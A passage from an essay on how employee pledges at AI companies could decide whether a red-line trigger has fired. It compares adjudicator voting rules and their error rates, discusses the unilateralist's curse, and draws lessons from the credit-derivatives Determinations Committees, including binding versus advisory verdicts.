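None of the four adjudicators does well on all five tests, so an organizer may want to use two, such as a panel and a vote of the signatories. Two adjudicators can catch each other's mistakes, but they can also contradict each other in public. The organizer has to decide what happens if they disagree, preferably before anyone claims the trigger has fired.

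### Requiring both, or accepting either

Suppose two adjudicators make mistakes independently. Each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the trigger has not fired, and misses it 20% of the time when it has. If the pledge requires a yes from both, a false alarm requires both to be wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But both recognize a fired trigger only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so misses rise to 36%. If a yes from either is enough, false alarms rise to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% and misses fall to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

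Compared with using one adjudicator, requiring both to find that the trigger has fired reduces false alarms by nine percentage points and increases missed triggers by sixteen. Accepting a finding from either one has the opposite effect, by the same amounts. If the trigger has fired in half of the cases that people bring, requiring both is better when a false alarm is more than 16/9 (about 1.8) times as bad as a miss. Otherwise, accepting either is better. The colleague on a visa, who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, would therefore want to require both, while someone who mainly fears a catastrophe would accept a finding from either one.

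These figures depend heavily on the adjudicators being independent, which is hard to get. In the Astra case, nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI, so a panel and an organizer would have been reading the same announcements. The right-hand columns below assume that half the time all the adjudicators follow one shared source, which is wrong as often as any single adjudicator.

| Rule | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, half shared | Misses, half shared |
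|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjudicator | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Both of two | 1% | 36% | 5.5% | 28% |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% | 14.5% | 12% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |

If the adjudicators always followed the same source, every row would show 10% and 20%, and the extra adjudicators would add only delay. An organizer should choose adjudicators who have different sources of information, such as employees who saw what happened and an evaluator who tested the model. It also helps if each adjudicator writes down a finding before seeing the others'.

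Requiring any two of three adjudicators to agree reduces both kinds of error, but the organizer may find it hard to recruit even one willing adjudicator, let alone three.

### Why no single party should pull the trigger

If a yes from any one adjudicator is enough, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of adjudicators. With four adjudicators as reliable as these, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 34%.

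Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Several people share a goal, and any one of them can take a step that affects the whole group. Each judges honestly whether the step is wise, but their judgments vary, and the person most in favor goes ahead. The step therefore happens more often than it should, even if nobody is reckless. The problem resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

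One remedy is for each person to consider why the others have held back. Suppose the trigger at first seemed as likely to have fired as not, and an organizer then concludes that it has. Based on that judgment alone, the chance that it has fired is 89%. If three other equally reliable adjudicators have examined the case independently and each concluded that it has not, the chance drops to 8%.

This holds only if the other three have seen the evidence and can speak freely. If the company has pressured them all, or the organizer has a document they lack, their answers should count for much less. Giving everyone a veto would be no better, because four adjudicators who all had to agree would miss a fired trigger 59% of the time. It makes more sense to let one party open a case but not decide it.

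### The committees that declare a default

Financial firms already use a system of this kind for credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on somebody else's debt. The seller pays the buyer if a particular company or government suffers a "credit event," such as bankruptcy. Until 2009, each buyer had to send the seller notices citing published evidence of the event, and one seller who disputed it could hold up a chain of other contracts. Now five regional Determinations Committees can decide once, for everyone who trades on standard terms, whether a credit event has occurred. *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review commissioned by ISDA, the industry's trade body, assesses how well the committees work.

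The members are firms that trade the contracts. According to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026), most of the committees that took office in April 2026 have eleven voting members. Eight are dealers, such as JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank, and the other three are the investment firms Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO. A ruling that a credit event has occurred needs 80% of the votes, so if all eleven vote, nine must agree and any three can block it.

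Members may therefore be ruling on contracts that will make or lose them money, and they can't step aside for that reason. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a firm has to vote unless the ruling is about that firm or an affiliate. Each firm must have a written policy on conflicts of interest, but the person who casts its vote may know what position it holds. One regulator reminded ISDA's reviewers that banks had conflict policies when traders were manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

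The best defense of the arrangement is that the interests partly cancel out. *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults* points out that every contract has a buyer and a seller, so there will almost always be arguments on both sides, and that the public can see how each firm voted. ISDA's review found broad agreement that the committees usually get the answer right, though nine of the organizations it consulted were members. Signatories' interests are less balanced, because unvested shares give most of them a reason to favor the same answer.

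The committees are fairly quick. Over five years they received 142 questions and answered about 20% within seven days and 57% within 30, though a few took months. If a vote on a credit event falls short of 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) sets out the procedure. The reviewers are judges, senior barristers or people with at least ten years of relevant experience, and the committee can't approve anyone who worked for a member in the previous three years. They have twelve business days to choose, by a vote of at least two to one, one of the answers the committee was divided between. By April 2024, the committees had needed external review only four times.

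In August 2017, the Asian committee dismissed a question about Noble Group, a commodity trading company, without answering it. A dismissal binds nobody, so traders could still try to claim payment by sending each other notices, which is what the committees exist to prevent. The committee was soon asked whether such notices would be valid. To avoid a repeat, ISDA's reviewers proposed a verdict of "not proven," which would stop traders from pressing their claims privately but let any of them reopen the case with new evidence.

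The reviewers also wanted up to three independent members, who could block a ruling by voting together, and a right for firms with a conflict to step aside. Reform has been slow. *Strengthening DC Governance* (O'Malia, 2025) reported that the committees voted in July 2025 to create a separate body to oversee their rules. That October, the new body, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025), voted to seek an administrator on the premise that traders would generally stop making the decisions. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global Market Intelligence had won the job, but the listed duties are mostly administrative, such as acting as secretary and building a website. The committees' voting members are still trading firms.

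A pledge can copy these procedures more easily than their effect. Once a committee rules, firms that owe money under existing contracts have to pay even if they disagree. The committees also get about 28 questions a year and tend to follow their earlier decisions, while a pledge's adjudicators may decide only one case.

### Rules to write in advance

The table gives one possible rule for each problem that adjudicators are likely to meet.

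| Problem | Possible rule | Test it helps | Test it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the facts and the wording are in dispute | An evaluator establishes the facts and a panel applies the red line | Competence, and confidentiality if only the evaluator reads company secrets | Speed |
| The panel is closely divided | Four votes out of five settle the matter either way, and otherwise three outside reviewers decide | Capture, since winning over three panelists is no longer enough | Speed |
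| Two adjudicators disagree, or a vote is tied | A reviewer chosen by lot breaks the tie | Split verdict, since signatories get one answer | Competence, since the reviewer arrives late |
| Nobody rules by the deadline | The signatories vote within four days | Speed | Competence |
| A panelist is absent or has a conflict | An alternate chosen by lot takes over | Capture | Speed, if the alternate has to catch up |
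| Some panelists disagree with the verdict | The panel publishes the tally and an unsigned dissent | Competence, since weak reasoning is easier to spot | Split verdict |

Dividing the work between a fact-finder and a panel suits disputes like the one over "Critical," where people needed to know both what the agents had done and what "hardened" meant. In February 2026, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed a similar idea of giving outside reviewers a set of agreed facts instead of having two camps argue everything at length. The fact-finder may answer the wrong questions, as METR would have for a pledge about OpenAI's safeguards, so the panel should send its questions before the fact-finder agrees terms with the company.

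Requiring four of five votes for a yes greatly increases missed triggers, as it did on the earlier panel, unless cases that fall short go to someone else. The rule in the table requires four votes for either a yes or a no and sends the remaining cases to three reviewers. If each panelist and reviewer is independently right 80% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 3% of the time, compared with 6% for a simple majority of the panel. Only about a quarter of cases need the reviewers. The real gain is probably smaller, because a case that divides five experts is likely to be hard for three more.

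Ties are rare on a panel of five but quite likely between two adjudicators. Giving the panel's chair the casting vote would be quicker than choosing a reviewer by lot, but the company would know whom to try to influence. The organizer could instead treat a tie as a finding that the trigger has not fired. With two adjudicators, this is the same as requiring both to agree that it has, so it misses as many triggers.

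The hardest rule to write is what happens when the panel misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as a no, the company gains by stalling. If it counts as a yes, the company has a reason to hand over documents promptly, but a panelist who wants a walkout can trigger the pledge by stalling, and few people would resign over a missed deadline. When outside reviewers miss their deadline, the Determinations Committees appoint a new panel and start again. That would suit an AI company, which could keep working in the meantime. Passing the question to the signatories seems better, even though many of them will know less than the panel did.

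A panel that has no more evidence to consider could also announce "not proven," as ISDA's reviewers suggested. Unlike a "not yet" vote, this would mean that the panel can't tell whether the company has met the trigger condition, and the company would find it harder to claim that the panel had cleared it.

Conflict-of-interest rules can also be abused. If a job offer disqualifies a panelist, a company can remove a hostile one by offering her a job, though if the replacement is chosen by lot, the company can't be sure the new panelist will be less hostile. The panel also needs a firm quorum. A Determinations Committee needs 80% of its voting members at its first meeting, but if too few attend, the requirement falls to 60% and then to 50%. With eleven members, six could eventually meet, and five of those six could rule for the whole market. If the quorum for a five-member pledge panel could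 similarly fall to three, two people could call a walkout.

The finance industry is undecided about publishing dissents. Its outside reviewers publish each person's vote and a summary that includes any dissenting views. But *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft by the law firm Linklaters, would have the committees explain their decisions without mentioning dissent unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include it. Several people told ISDA's reviewers that members dislike casting minority votes because other traders have accused dissenters of voting for their own profit. The reviewers thought that publishing the minority's reasons would help people see that disagreement can be honest. An unsigned dissent keeps most of that benefit and gives panelists some protection, though readers may guess who wrote it if the panel has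 only five members.

The organizer also has to decide whether anyone can change the rules during a case. ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025) ruled out changes that could affect a live credit event. Within a year, the committees had found this too rigid. The Linklaters draft would let them amend the rules for a case in progress, including in "the general interest of the market," which could cover almost anything. A pledge could safely let its panel extend a deadline once, but a panel that could rewrite the red line during a dispute would lose the trust of whichever side the change hurt.

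A panel could announce its verdict on a Friday evening, giving signatories the weekend to find out what their colleagues intend to do, though the company would have the same weekend to talk them out of acting. The governance committee has similarly discussed releasing major decisions at least an hour after markets close, so that traders can absorb the news overnight.

### Binding and advisory verdicts

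A pledge can make the verdict binding, so that signatories promise to follow it even if they disagree, or advisory, so that each signatory decides what to do after hearing the adjudicator's opinion. Nobody can enforce either kind of verdict, but the two create different expectations.

The best argument for a binding verdict is that the outcome can change even if only a few of the people who disagree with the verdict follow it. In the earlier example, 44 of 200 signatories rejected the verdict and the walkout collapsed. If four of those 44 had kept a promise to follow verdicts they disagreed with, 160 people would have been ready to act. The most cautious group required that many, so all 160 would have walked out.

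A binding promise also lets an employee make the hard decision at a calmer time, when she signs, before her manager has offered her a bonus to stay or a friend has argued that this case is an exception. She may also find it easier to tell her boss "I promised" than "I have concluded that you crossed the line." All the organizations that ISDA's reviewers consulted wanted some process that binds everyone in the market, presumably including some that had lost money on past rulings.

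One argument for an advisory verdict is that the adjudicator may raise a false alarm. In that case the 44 doubters are right, and the same four people, by keeping their promise, turn a harmless mistake into a walkout of 160. Under an advisory verdict, employees who know something that the adjudicator doesn't can act on it, and signatories can set their own standard of proof. A company also gains less by capturing an adjudicator whose verdict isn't binding.

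An advisory pledge would probably also attract more signatures. If the 50 most cautious people in the example refused to sign anything binding, at most 150 could walk out. This smaller walkout would be no sturdier, since the next most cautious group needs 120 people to take part, which is 80% of those left.

The better choice depends partly on what people have promised to do. A binding verdict is easier to defend when it calls only for a stoppage of a few weeks than when it calls for resignation, which is harder to undo.

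A pledge could also use both kinds in turn. A yes from a fast adjudicator would bind all signatories to stop work for one week while a slower adjudicator checked the finding. If the slower one agreed, it would recommend a longer stoppage, and each signatory would decide whether to join. With the independent error rates used earlier, the adjudicators would call a mistaken one-week stoppage 10% of the time but recommend a mistaken longer one only 1% of the time. They would still miss 36% of the cases that deserved a longer stoppage. The one-week stoppage would also show the company who had signed, even if the slower adjudicator then found that the trigger had not fired.
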